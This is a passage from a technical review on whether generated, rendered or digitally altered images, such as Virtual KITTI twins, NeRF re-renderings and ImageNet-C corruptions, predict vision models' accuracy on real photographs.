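Researchers have developed pairs of measures, most commonly precision and recall, because a tester can't tell odd images from missing ones with a single number. The tester draws a ball in feature space around each photograph, reaching as far as, say, its third-nearest neighbour among the other photographs. These balls mark the region where photographs occur. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region, and so measures realism. Recall is the share of photographs that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. The figure of 0.263 for GenSyn10, the generated counterpart to a collection of tiny photographs, is this kind of recall.

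Recall can be too high when the generated set contains outliers. A generated image far from all the others has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, which may contain many photographs that aren't close to any generated image. A variant called coverage avoids this by putting the balls around the photographs instead and counting how many contain at least one generated image. Even so, if 1 percent of photographs show a rare situation, omitting it from the generated set lowers coverage by at most 1 percentage point. A tester who cares about night scenes or wheelchairs should therefore calculate coverage for those photographs alone.

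Checking properties one at a time can also reveal a loss of variety that a combined score misses. *3D-StyleGAN2-ADA* compared generated prostate scans with real ones on 23 properties of texture and shape, using a second group of real scans as a baseline. The generated scans were very close to the real ones on measures that combined all the properties. But individual properties, such as volume and surface area, had clearly different distributions, and these differences were larger and more frequent than those between the two groups of real scans. The generator had captured typical anatomy but perhaps not its full range.

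Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built a toolkit around this idea. It is called ScoreCard, and Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tried it on tissue slides, mammograms and head scans. The toolkit reports how closely the generated features match those of patients, and separately how much of the patients' range they span. It also checks the images against rules, such as limits on the shape of a cell or a skull. With N generated images and K rules, the violation rate is

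CVR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ),

where I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if image sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of images that break at least one rule. An image with an impossible blood vessel can look realistic and have little effect on the FID, but it counts here. It is sensible to read this rate next to the figures for range, because some of those, such as the variance, go up when a generator produces deformed images. Kahaki and colleagues deliberately don't merge the results into one grade, and they present them as an aid to expert judgement.

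### Training a network to tell the sets apart

All of these measures rely on properties or features that somebody chose beforehand, whereas a real-or-generated classifier learns its own. The tester labels the photographs "real" and the other images "generated", trains a network to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on new images, half of them real. An accuracy of 50 percent means that this network found no difference it could use to separate the two sets, and 100 percent means that it labeled every test image correctly.

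The accuracy measures how separable the sets are, whatever the reason. If all the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are not, a network can reach nearly 100 percent by detecting traces of compression. The tester should therefore give both sets the same file format, size and cropping before training. Two collections of real photographs may also be easy to separate, for example because they come from different cameras or countries, so a baseline is as useful here as for the FID.

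The tester also can't infer from a high accuracy whether recognition models will be affected. Suppose someone copies a million photographs and changes the top left pixel of every copy to the same shade of green. A classifier that uses only this pixel will almost always distinguish the copies from the originals, yet nearly every recognition model will score the same on both.

### What separability implies about error rates

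There is a precise connection between the classifier's accuracy and the errors of recognition models. Let P be the distribution of photographs and Q the distribution of generated images. For any group of images A, write P(A) for the share of photographs that belong to the group and Q(A) for the share of generated images that do. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these shares for any possible group:

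TV(P, Q) = max over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Now take any recognition model, and assume that both sets share a labelling rule, so that the correct label depends only on the image and not on where it came from. The images that the model gets wrong then form one fixed group, W. The model's error rate is P(W) on photographs and Q(W) on generated images. Since no group has a larger difference than the total variation distance,

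|P(W) − Q(W)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If a tester could show that the distance is below 0.03, they would know without running any models that no model's accuracy differs by more than 3 points between the two sets. This bound assumes that both sets follow the same labelling rule. A rendering program breaks that rule if it labels cars that a human labeller would have skipped, and the resulting errors must be added to the bound.

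The real-or-generated classifier provides information about the distance. Let A be the group of images that it labels "real". On an even mix its accuracy is

a = ½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)],

which rearranges to P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest difference of this kind, so it must be at least 2a − 1.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | at least 0 |
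| 54% | at least 0.08 |
| 75% | at least 0.50 |
| 90% | at least 0.80 |
| 99% | at least 0.98 |

With an accuracy of 99 percent, the guarantee is almost useless, because a model can meet it and still be wrong on 1 percent of generated images and 99 percent of photographs.

Low accuracy is only limited evidence that the distance is small, because the table gives minimum distances. If a classifier gets 54 percent right, the distance could be 0.08, or it could be 0.9 and the classifier could be bad at the task. The same is true when people get 54 percent right on an even mix. To certify a 3-point margin this way, a tester would have to show that no possible classifier could exceed 51.5 percent, which can't be shown by training more classifiers.

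### The Berlin experiments

In an October 2026 study, Odunlami and colleagues at the Technische Universität Berlin examined how separable photographs and current generated images are in practice. They took all 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and the generators used that description as their prompt. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole collection. HunyuanImage 3.0 was so expensive to run that the team stopped it at 1,000 images, bringing the generated total to 32,200. Matching the content this way prevents a classifier from separating the sets just because one contains more snow or more cubs.

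The researchers trained V-JEPA, a network whose own training data didn't include ImageNet, to tell photographs from generated images. They measured its accuracy within each class and averaged the results for each generator. The accuracy was still close to perfect, although many of the generated images look entirely photographic to a person. By the argument above, the total variation distance must then be close to 1.

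With such a large distance, a model can be right on generated images and wrong on photographs. One such model combines a perfect recognition model with a real-or-generated classifier, and reverses the recognition model's answer whenever the classifier outputs "real". For a task with two possible labels, the combined model's error rate is P(A) on photographs and Q(A) on generated images, so the gap is exactly 2a − 1.

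Odunlami and colleagues produced the same effect in a single network by training it on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. This is the classifier that misclassified at most 0.5 percent of generated images and 99.25 percent of real ones. No network could do this if the two sets overlapped substantially, because similar images would need opposite labels.

The ordinary models behaved quite differently. The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families, from simple convolutional networks to transformers, and varied their depth, width and other settings at random. They trained every network only on generated images with correct labels, then tested it on new generated images and photographs. For each generator, the two error rates lay close to a rising straight line. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where r², the square of Pearson's correlation,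 was 0.92, so a network's error on generated images accounted for 92 percent of the variation in its error on photographs.

The bound and the correlation are compatible because the bound covers every possible model, whereas the 90 networks are a sample of what ordinary training produces. A network reverses its answers on photographs only if something in training rewards it for doing so. When all the training images are generated, detecting that an image is generated doesn't help the network classify it. Spots, stripes, ears and snouts are useful for the task, and they also appear in photographs of big cats and bears. The researchers attribute the correlation to such built-in tendencies of neural networks, but consider it an open question why the typical case is so much better than the worst one.

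They also ran simpler experiments using points in a plane instead of images, with a boundary dividing two classes. When they moved the generated points along the boundary until the generated and real sets no longer overlapped, a network trained on the generated points could often still classify the real ones much better than chance. Moving the generated points across the boundary removed one class from the training set, and the error rose almost at once to the level of guessing. Near that point, some training runs still performed as well as possible, while others were already at chance. So training on a set that is completely separable from the real one can do little harm or a great deal, depending on whether the difference between the sets is related to the labels, which nobody knows in advance for real images.

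Switching to the Wasserstein distance does not restore the guarantee if the model is sufficiently flexible. This distance measures how far one would have to move the generated images to turn them into photographs. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, for such a model, the same reversal is possible however small the distance is. Changing one green pixel barely moves an image, so the distance is tiny in that example even though the sets are separable. The related FID equals the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell-shaped distributions with the given averages and covariances.

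What does help is a limit on how abruptly the model can change its answer. Let f(x) be the model's score for image x, positive for one class and negative for the other, and suppose that it can't change by more than L per unit of distance. The score then can't change sign within a distance of |f(x)|/L. If the true odds of the two labels, on a logarithmic scale, are f\*(x) and can't change by more than L\* per unit, then every correctly classified generated image is the centre of a ball of radius

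r(x) = min{|f(x)|/L, |f\*(x)|/L\*}

in which the model makes no mistake that the best possible classifier would avoid. The model's extra error on photographs, compared with that best classifier, is at most the share of photographs outside all the balls. This is a proper guarantee even for sets that don't overlap. The researchers checked it on points in a plane. For photographs it would require knowing L\*, which nobody does, and a network whose score can change sharply has very small balls.

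The correlation among the 90 networks is encouraging, but it supports only a fairly narrow claim. A correlation can be high despite a large constant gap, and a high value is easier to get with networks that differ so widely in design and size.

More importantly, all 90 models had been trained on generated images. A tester usually has a model trained on photographs, to which generated images are unfamiliar. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that results can be very different depending on which kind of image a model was trained on and which it was tested on. Evidence about models trained on photographs therefore has to come from running such models on both sets.

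### A statistical test for generated medical images

Errors matter more when generated images are meant to replace patients. Scanner manufacturers must run long and expensive clinical trials before the FDA approves a new device, and the agency is exploring whether generated images could shorten them. In November 2026, researchers from Virginia Tech, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Texas Tech and Princeton published a tool for this purpose in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), it combines statistics with computational topology, the study of shape by computer. The team tried it on generated mammograms and patient data involving different radiation doses, and is talking to the FDA about adapting it for reviews before and after approval.

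*TopOC* (2024), which applies topology to cancer diagnosis, explains how to get topological features from an image. The computer turns a greyscale image into a series of black-and-white ones by gradually raising a brightness threshold. As the threshold rises, separate patches appear and merge, and holes open and fill up. The computer records the threshold b at which each patch or hole appears and the threshold d at which it disappears. All the pairs (b, d) together form a persistence diagram. A feature that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is usually part of the image's structure, while one that disappears right away is often noise.

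A statistical test can then check whether the diagrams from one group of images are plausible for another. *Central Limit Theorems for Functionals of Persistence Diagrams* (2026) develops such a test, separate from the PNAS tool, and tries it on 40 images of breast cancer tissue and 40 of a benign condition. With the benign images as the standard, and at the usual 5 percent level, the test rejected 92.5 percent of the cancer images using patches and 77.5 percent using holes. It worked only when the researchers pooled all the points in a diagram. Dividing the diagram into smaller regions left many of those regions empty, and the test's assumption of a normal distribution no longer held.

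Tests like these can show that generated tissue has the wrong structure, including faults that an FID based on ImageNet features might miss. They are less suited to proving that nothing is wrong, which would take an equivalence test, and even that would cover only what persistence diagrams record. These diagrams don't contain the position of a patch, so an image and its mirror image have the same diagram, and the tests can miss a lump on the wrong side of the breast.

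Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech and one of the tool's developers, says the aim is for trials with generated data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. The announcement gives no figures for how often the tool would pass a set that leads to a different conclusion. Measuring this would require running some trials with both generated and patient images, having the same diagnostic software or the same radiologists read both at each dose, and checking whether the sets that passed also led to the same conclusion about the device.

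## Do rendered copies of real street scenes give the same scores?

Street scenes are unusually easy to copy. A car that records driving data logs its own position and those of the vehicles around it, so a graphics program can put the same traffic on the same road and render it from the same path. Some copies give almost the same scores as the photographs, while on others a detector loses more than half its score. The gap depends on the graphics, how people labelled the photographs, and who chose the settings.

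### Virtual KITTI

KITTI is a collection of videos recorded, mostly in sunshine, from a car that drove around Karlsruhe with cameras, a laser scanner and GPS. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five of these videos in the Unity game engine as Virtual KITTI, in which every rendered frame corresponds to a real one. They took the camera's path from the GPS log and the position of each car from the existing labels. They placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand, then adjusted a virtual sun until the brightness and shadows resembled the video. Each scene took one person about a day.

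Gaidon and colleagues tested tracking, in which a program detects the cars in each frame and follows each one across frames. The usual score, called tracking accuracy, starts at 100 percent and subtracts missed cars, false alarms and mixed-up identities as a share of all labelled cars. One tracker averaged 81.7 percent on the real videos and 82.2 percent on the copies, and another averaged 85.9 and 86.0. They concluded that models trained on real images behave similarly on real and rendered videos, so the copies could be used to measure the effect of weather. Adding fog to the copies lowered accuracy by 45 points for one tracker and 57 for the other.

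This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the trackers' settings partly to produce it. For each pair of videos, they ran an automatic search for settings that gave high and similar accuracy on both. Someone testing a finished tracker can't do that, since its settings are already fixed.

Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rendered the same five scenes with better lighting and materials, and repeated the comparison with a newer detector. Average accuracy was 91.5 percent on the real videos and 91.2 percent on the copies. They fitted the tracker's settings to each pair of real and rendered videos, and conclude only that, for every pair, some settings make both accuracies high and similar. The scores also depend on these settings. They scored the same real videos twice, once with settings fitted alongside the old copies and once alongside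 the new ones. On the crowded city street, accuracy on the real video was 86.3 percent the first time and 89.9 percent the second, a difference twelve times the average gap between real and rendered videos.

Cabon and colleagues found less consistent agreement with a network that they used unchanged to estimate distances from a single camera. On the crowded street, its average relative error was 19 percent for the photographs and 20 percent for both versions of the copy. On a road leading to a busy intersection, the error was 11 percent for the photographs, 16 percent for the old copy and 23 percent for the new one, even though the new copy looks better.

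The measured effect of weather also changed with the graphics. Rain lowered tracking accuracy by 30 points in the old copies and 17 in the new ones, while sunset lowered it by 7.5 points in the old copies and 2.5 in the new ones. Cabon and colleagues caution that the two versions produce these conditions in very different ways. Determining which rain estimate is better would require recordings of the same drives in real rain.

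### Two detectors and nine scenes

In 2024, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a comparison without fitted settings. They used a small and a large version of the YOLOv8 detector, both trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. They ran both versions on the five KITTI scenes and the improved copies, and on their own intersection in Eindhoven in four conditions. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the detector's boxes have the right label and fit a labelled vehicle. They accepted a fairly loose fit because they cared more about whether the detector found a vehicle than exactly where it drew the box.

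| Scene | Small, real | Small, rendered | Large, real | Large, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 01, crowded street | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| KITTI 02, busy intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KITTI 06, mostly parked camera | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI 18, forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KITTI 20, highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, day | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
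| Eindhoven, day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Eindhoven, night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

On the KITTI scenes, the mean absolute error was 0.07 for the small detector and 0.04 for the large one. At the intersection, whose renderings are not twins, the errors were 0.17 and 0.09, respectively.

A tester might also want to know which kinds of scene are hard. For each detector, the rankings of the five KITTI scenes by score on photographs and on copies have a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.7. The forest road is the easiest scene and the busy intersection the hardest in both rankings, but the scene with the parked camera is fourth on photographs and second on copies. This is weak evidence because, with only five scenes, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 percent of the time. The second detector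 adds little evidence because it ran on the same images.

The large detector beat the small one in every row of the table, on both real and rendered images. This ranking was easy to reproduce because the detectors differ so much in size. The renderings reproduced the margin less accurately. At the intersection, the large detector led by 0.08 to 0.14 on the photographs and by 0.18 to 0.21 on the renderings.

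Whether a copy counted as different from the original depended on the statistical test. Across ten KITTI comparisons (five scenes, each with two detectors), an unpaired t-test found no significant difference in five, while a paired test found none in only two. Those two were the busy intersection with the small detector and the parked camera with the large one, so no copy passed the paired test with both detectors. For the large detector at the busy intersection, both averages round to 0.50, yet the paired test found a significant difference. An equivalence test might have shown that this difference was too small to matter. The p-values are probably also too low, because the tests treat neighbouring video frames as independent even though they show nearly the same cars.

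### When the labels disagree

To find out why the scores differed, the TNO team counted the errors and looked at examples. These are the counts for the large detector on the crowded street.

| | Photographs | Rendered twins |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles | 2,898 | 5,327 |
| Boxes from the detector | 5,581 | 4,559 |
| False alarms | 3,028 | 913 |
| Missed vehicles | 345 | 1,681 |

The rendered copies are supposed to show the same traffic as the photographs, but they have 84 percent more labelled vehicles, largely because the program also labelled hidden cars that human labellers had skipped. This difference in labelling accounts for many of the false alarms on the photographs and many of the misses on the copies.

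This mismatch can make a copy look harder or easier than the original, depending on the measure. The detector found 88 percent of the labelled vehicles in the photographs but only 68 percent in the twins, which makes the twins seem much harder. However, they seem much easier when measured by the share of its boxes that were correct, which was 80 percent on the twins and 46 percent on the photographs. The detector also found more vehicles in the twins, 3,646 against 2,553. Average precision combines both effects, so a gap in it may reflect the labelling as much as the images.

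The pattern across scenes fits this explanation. The crowded street and the highway have the largest surplus of labels in the copies, at 84 and 33 percent, and they are the only scenes where both detectors scored clearly lower on the copies. Gaidon and colleagues also blamed inconsistent hand labels for some of the score gaps in their study. One tracker there followed 74 percent of cars for most of their time in view in the real videos but only 64 percent in the copies, though overall accuracy matched. Neither team relabeled the photographs by the program's rule and scored the detectors again, which would test the explanation directly.

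Labels don't explain every difference. On the forest road, the photographs and the twins have exactly 1,413 labels each, but the large detector raised 1,022 false alarms on the photographs and 267 on the twins. The team found that many objects in the real video were missing from the twins. In one frame, at least five cars are visible in the photograph and three in its twin. The photographs are also generally noisier and more cluttered, which gives a detector more chances to make mistakes.

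Comparing only the detector's output avoids the labelling problem. The team plotted the detector's confidence in each box against the box's height in the picture, which indicates how far away the vehicle is. They expected confidence to rise as cars came closer and to fall for cars cut off by the edge of the frame. They fitted curves to the real and rendered results for each scene. The curves were statistically indistinguishable in only three of the ten comparisons. The boxes also sat at different heights in the two sets, perhaps because the virtual camera points slightly further upward than the real one.

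At the intersection, the detectors often missed the rendered trucks or labelled them as cars. The score is an average over classes, so a few badly recognised trucks can lower it a lot. Trucks were also rarer in the real videos than in the rendered scenes, where the program placed one for every eight cars. Scoring cars alone brought the results closer together, but most of the differences remained significant.

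Some of the errors did match. On both real and rendered images, the detectors regularly labelled vehicles in the top corners as airplanes.

### Night, rain and other weather

The four Eindhoven conditions allow a small check of trend agreement. In dry weather, nightfall lowered the real score by 0.03 for each detector, but the rendered score by 0.19 for the small detector and 0.17 for the large one. The detectors missed many distant cars in the rendered night scenes. At night, rain lowered the real scores by 0.11 and 0.15 but slightly raised the rendered ones. The program represented rain by making the road more reflective, which may leave out whatever made the real images difficult.

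The drop in scores on the renderings came entirely from darkness, but most of the drop on the photographs appeared only when it was both dark and raining. A developer relying on the renderings would have worked on the wrong condition. Comparing only dry days with rainy nights would have hidden this difference, because the total drops were quite similar. The small detector lost 0.14 on the photographs and 0.17 on the renderings, and the large one lost 0.18 and 0.14. The real figures are uncertain, since each condition comes from 60 labelled frames of a single 15-minute video, and the traffic differed between videos.

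Larger datasets cover more weather but lack matching real scenes. The SHIFT paper compares its dataset, which has 2.5 million labelled frames, with the real images of BDD100K. Fokkinga and colleagues report that changes of weather and other conditions lowered detection scores in similar ways on both. However, detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and under clear skies in SHIFT. Glare and hard shadows could make real sunshine harder for detectors, but the comparison can't confirm this without matching scenes. Scores were also slightly higher on SHIFT, which suggests that its images are cleaner or more controlled than real ones.

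### Generating the image from the labels

Rosenzweig and colleagues generated their Cityscapes twins from the label maps of real photographs, so a twin's labels can't disagree with those of its photograph. The twins were the first half of a plan for testing a model on scenes that nobody has photographed. In the second half, the driving simulator CARLA supplies label maps of new situations, such as a child jumping into the street, and the same generator turns them into images, so the model is never tested on the simulator's own graphics. If the model's results on the twins agree with those on the photographs, its results on the new scenes should be informative too, provided that the simulator's label maps resemble real ones.

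The correlation between scores was the most encouraging of the researchers' three measures of agreement, at least for cars and people. The second measure compared the wrong labels the model gave on real and rendered frames. On a larger set of 15,000 frames, where the generator worked from smoother video, these errors were fairly similar for large surfaces such as roads and buildings. The model tended to mislabel sidewalks as road or building in both versions. Results for smaller objects were less stable.

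The third measure was the rule-based program that easily told photographs from twins by the model's output. It used 35 quantities, such as the model's uncertainty along the edge of an object, and worked best with a single threshold per rule. On the original 500 twins, most of the rules involved edges, possibly because the generator had trouble drawing them. The program was less accurate on the smoother videos, so better generation brought the model's behaviour closer to its behaviour on photographs.

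On the images made from CARLA's label maps, the model's average overlap with the correct regions was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.07 lower than on the twins. Its errors were also distributed differently. The new scenes may have been harder, or the generator may have handled the simulator's label maps badly. One image contained an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign. Deciding between these explanations would require photographs of the same situations, which the method was meant to replace.

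### Re-rendering a drive with a neural network

Game engines need a 3D model of every object, and the available models rarely match the actual cars and buildings. Neural rendering avoids this by fitting a 3D representation to the photographs and laser scans from one drive, then computing how the scene would look from a chosen viewpoint. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, uses a neural network as the representation. Gaussian splatting uses many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which are faster to draw.

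Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, compared detector scores on real photographs and rendered copies, using 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They left out night and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and spray. They withheld some frames from the renderer, had it recreate them, and ran three detectors on the photographs and the copies, with the same labels for both. The mean average precision, which here depends on locating each object in three dimensions, fell from 32.2 to 13.5 for FCOS3D (58 percent), from 38.6 to 20.2 for PETR (48 percent) and from 38.4 to 29.1 for BEVFormer (24 percent). PETR and BEVFormer scored almost the same on the photographs, but BEVFormer was 8.9 points ahead on the copies.

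The team also measured how closely each detector's outputs on the two versions matched. They treated its detections on the photographs as the correct answers and scored its detections on the twins against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the results. Identical outputs would score 100. FCOS3D scored 46, PETR 55 and BEVFormer 77.

Further training on a mix of photographs and re-rendered images reduced the drops to between 17 and 27 percent. This helps a developer who is willing to deploy the retrained detector, although PETR scored 3.5 points lower on photographs after retraining. Retraining doesn't help a developer who wants to test the original detector, because it produces a different model.

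Lim, Jeon and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (October 2026). They placed recorded South Korean drives in a simulator's detailed 3D model of the same two districts, with the real road network and buildings, and replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar one in a library. A diffusion model then turned the simulator's rendering into a photorealistic picture. Three detectors trained on photographs from these districts had the following mean average precision:

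| Detector | Photographs | Simulator rendering | After the diffusion model | Share of the real score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 61% |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 | 69% |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 | 59% |

The detectors lost 31 to 41 percent of their score even on the photorealistic version. PETR led DETR3D by 7 points on the photographs but trailed it by 1.5 on the generated images, so a buyer using these images would have picked the wrong detector. The diffusion model reduced the Fréchet distance to the photographs from 101 to 13 but closed only 15 to 27 percent of the gap in detection scores.

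Part of the remaining gap comes from misalignment. Lim and colleagues scored every version against the labels from the original drive, but the replacement vehicles differ in size and aren't in exactly the same place. The corners of their boxes were off by 0.57 metres on average, so a detector that located a replacement car perfectly could still lose points. Scoring the generated images against the simulator's own labels as well would have separated this error from the effect of appearance.

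The same images did much better as training data. An FCOS3D detector trained only on them scored 90 percent as high as one trained on photographs of the same scenes, when both were tested on photographs.

The drop for FCOS3D shrank from 58 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2026, and the drop for PETR shrank from 48 to 41 percent. These figures are compatible with progress, but the two studies used different drives, object classes and rendering methods. Lim and colleagues also had the harder task of starting from substitute vehicles, whereas the NeRF was fitted to photographs of the actual ones. The smallest drop in either study was 24 percent, for BEVFormer in 2024. Measuring progress would require running the same detectors on old and new re-renderings of the same drives.

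All of these comparisons also keep the camera on its recorded path, where re-rendering works best. A simulated car that brakes late or changes lanes soon leaves that path. When Lindström and colleagues moved the camera 2 metres to the side, BEVFormer's agreement with its output on the photographs fell from 77 to 60, even after they had trained it to cope with rendering flaws and adjusted the detections for the shift. Some of that decline would probably occur with real images too, since other objects come into view or disappear behind cars. They had no photographs from the shifted position, so they couldn't measure how much.

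Better renderers have not removed this limitation. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, still describe holes, floating fragments and inconsistent surfaces when the viewpoint moves by metres. They render the scene from the new position, repair the image with a diffusion model, and use the repaired image to correct the 3D scene. This gives cleaner images after a lane change. But if the original camera never saw behind a parked van, the diffusion model has to fill in something plausible, and a detector's result on that part of the image can't be checked against the recorded drive.

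## Do digitally altered photographs predict performance on photographs of the real condition?

Altered photographs keep the original scene, camera and labels, so they avoid several problems of copied streets. However, artificial fog or blur may not affect a model as real fog or blur does. Altered photographs often show which models will perform best under the real version of the same condition. They are less reliable for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose, and they predict little about other kinds of changes.

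### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard set of altered photographs. It contains 75 altered versions of each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, one for each of 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Most of the corruptions imitate something that can happen to a real picture.

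| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, random variation in the light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice crystals on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | different lighting, stretched regions, enlarged small images, file compression |

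Where possible, the program varies the effect from photograph to photograph. For fog, it draws a new random cloud pattern over each one. The pattern does not depend on distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

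CE(c) = Σₛ E_model(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the overall score is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7 percent, which means roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on the unaltered photographs, 23.9 percent compared with 43.5. When the researchers counted only the additional errors that the corruptions caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

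Because ImageNet-C includes 15 diverse corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich expected a better score to indicate a more robust model in general. That inference fails if the model was trained on those corruptions, so they asked researchers not to train on them. The score also doesn't estimate the error rate in use, because it weights all 15 corruptions equally, while their definition of robustness weights each one by how often it occurs in the world.

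### The challenge from unaltered photographs

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such alterations carries over to what they call natural shifts, in which the test photographs are unaltered but come from a different source. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 78 models with ordinary training and 86 with special training or design for robustness. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure), ObjectNet (objects against varied backgrounds), and still frames from two video collections.

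A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on everything else too. Among the ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A high score under a natural shift may therefore reflect nothing more than general accuracy. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

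where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from acc₁. They obtained β by fitting a straight line to the ordinary models, after converting each accuracy a to ln[a/(1 − a)], because the points lie closer to a line on that scale.

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift, and model B's falls from 90 to 76. If ordinary models with the same starting accuracies typically reach 68 and 79 percent under the shift (invented figures), A has an effective robustness of +7 points (75 − 68) and B of −3 (76 − 79), even though B is still more accurate. A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so the researchers separately checked whether it raised accuracy under the shift.

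They then compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to image corruptions, leaving out the ordinary models, and found a correlation of only 0.24. Three versions of one network, ResNeXt-101, illustrate this weak correlation.

| Training | Average accuracy on corrupted photographs | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.7% | −0.3 points |
| With heavily altered training images | 65.6% | +0.3 points |
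| With about a billion Instagram pictures | 60.8% | +1.6 points |

Altering the training images raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by 16 points, but it raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, by only 0.6 points. Compared with altering the images, training on Instagram pictures helped less on the corrupted photographs and more on ImageNetV2.

The correlation varied between natural shifts and was −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for the two sets of video frames. It also varied between corruptions. For ImageNetV2, using the public ImageNet-C files, it was 0.56 for robustness to changed brightness and 0.08 for robustness to Gaussian noise. Different implementations of the same corruption also gave different results. Robustness to defocus blur had a correlation of 0.39 with effective robustness on ObjectNet when the researchers used the public files, which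 are compressed as JPEGs, and −0.04 when they used their own version of the blur. A tester who searches 38 corruptions for the best predictor will therefore find a few good correlations partly by luck. Taori and colleagues also note that models trained on brightness changes or blur did not become substantially more robust to the new photographs.

The correlation of 0.24 is weaker evidence against altered photographs than it may seem. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 lay between about −1.4 and 2.1 points for almost all the models, which left little variation to correlate. More importantly, ImageNetV2 isn't a collection of foggy or blurred pictures. The study shows that ImageNet-C is a poor measure of general robustness, which its makers had hoped it would measure, but it doesn't show whether artificial blur predicts performance on real blur.

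### Real blur and real renditions

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurred photographs by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They tested ten networks on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The networks ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.94.

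Training improvements were larger on simulated blur than on real blur. The best training method tested combined AugMix, which applies random sequences of simple edits to the training pictures, with DeepAugment, which passes them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. This combination lowered ResNet-50's error from 65 to 45 percent on simulated blur, but only from 58.7 to 51.7 percent on real blur. A developer could have used simulated blur to choose the training method, but would have expected nearly three times the improvement seen on real blur.

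Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether training on altered images helps a network recognize unaltered pictures that look very different from those in ImageNet. They collected 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, embroidery and toys. The same training method lowered ResNet-50's error on them from 63.9 to 53.2 percent, while its error on ordinary photographs hardly changed. This contradicts the strong claim that such methods never help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues accepted the result, and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions for a network trained this way.

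The benefit of training on altered images did not extend to every natural shift. On shopfronts in France, a network trained on North American shopfronts had an error rate of 56.7 percent, about twice its usual rate. DeepAugment raised this to 59.1 percent, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4 percent. Altered training images probably make a network less dependent on fine texture, which helps with embroidery and blur, but they don't show what French shopfronts look like.

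In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that models performed better when the alterations used in training were more similar to the test corruptions. When they replaced ImageNet-C's corruptions with perceptually dissimilar ones, several popular training methods helped considerably less, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C was specific to the corruptions it includes.

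### Choosing better corruptions

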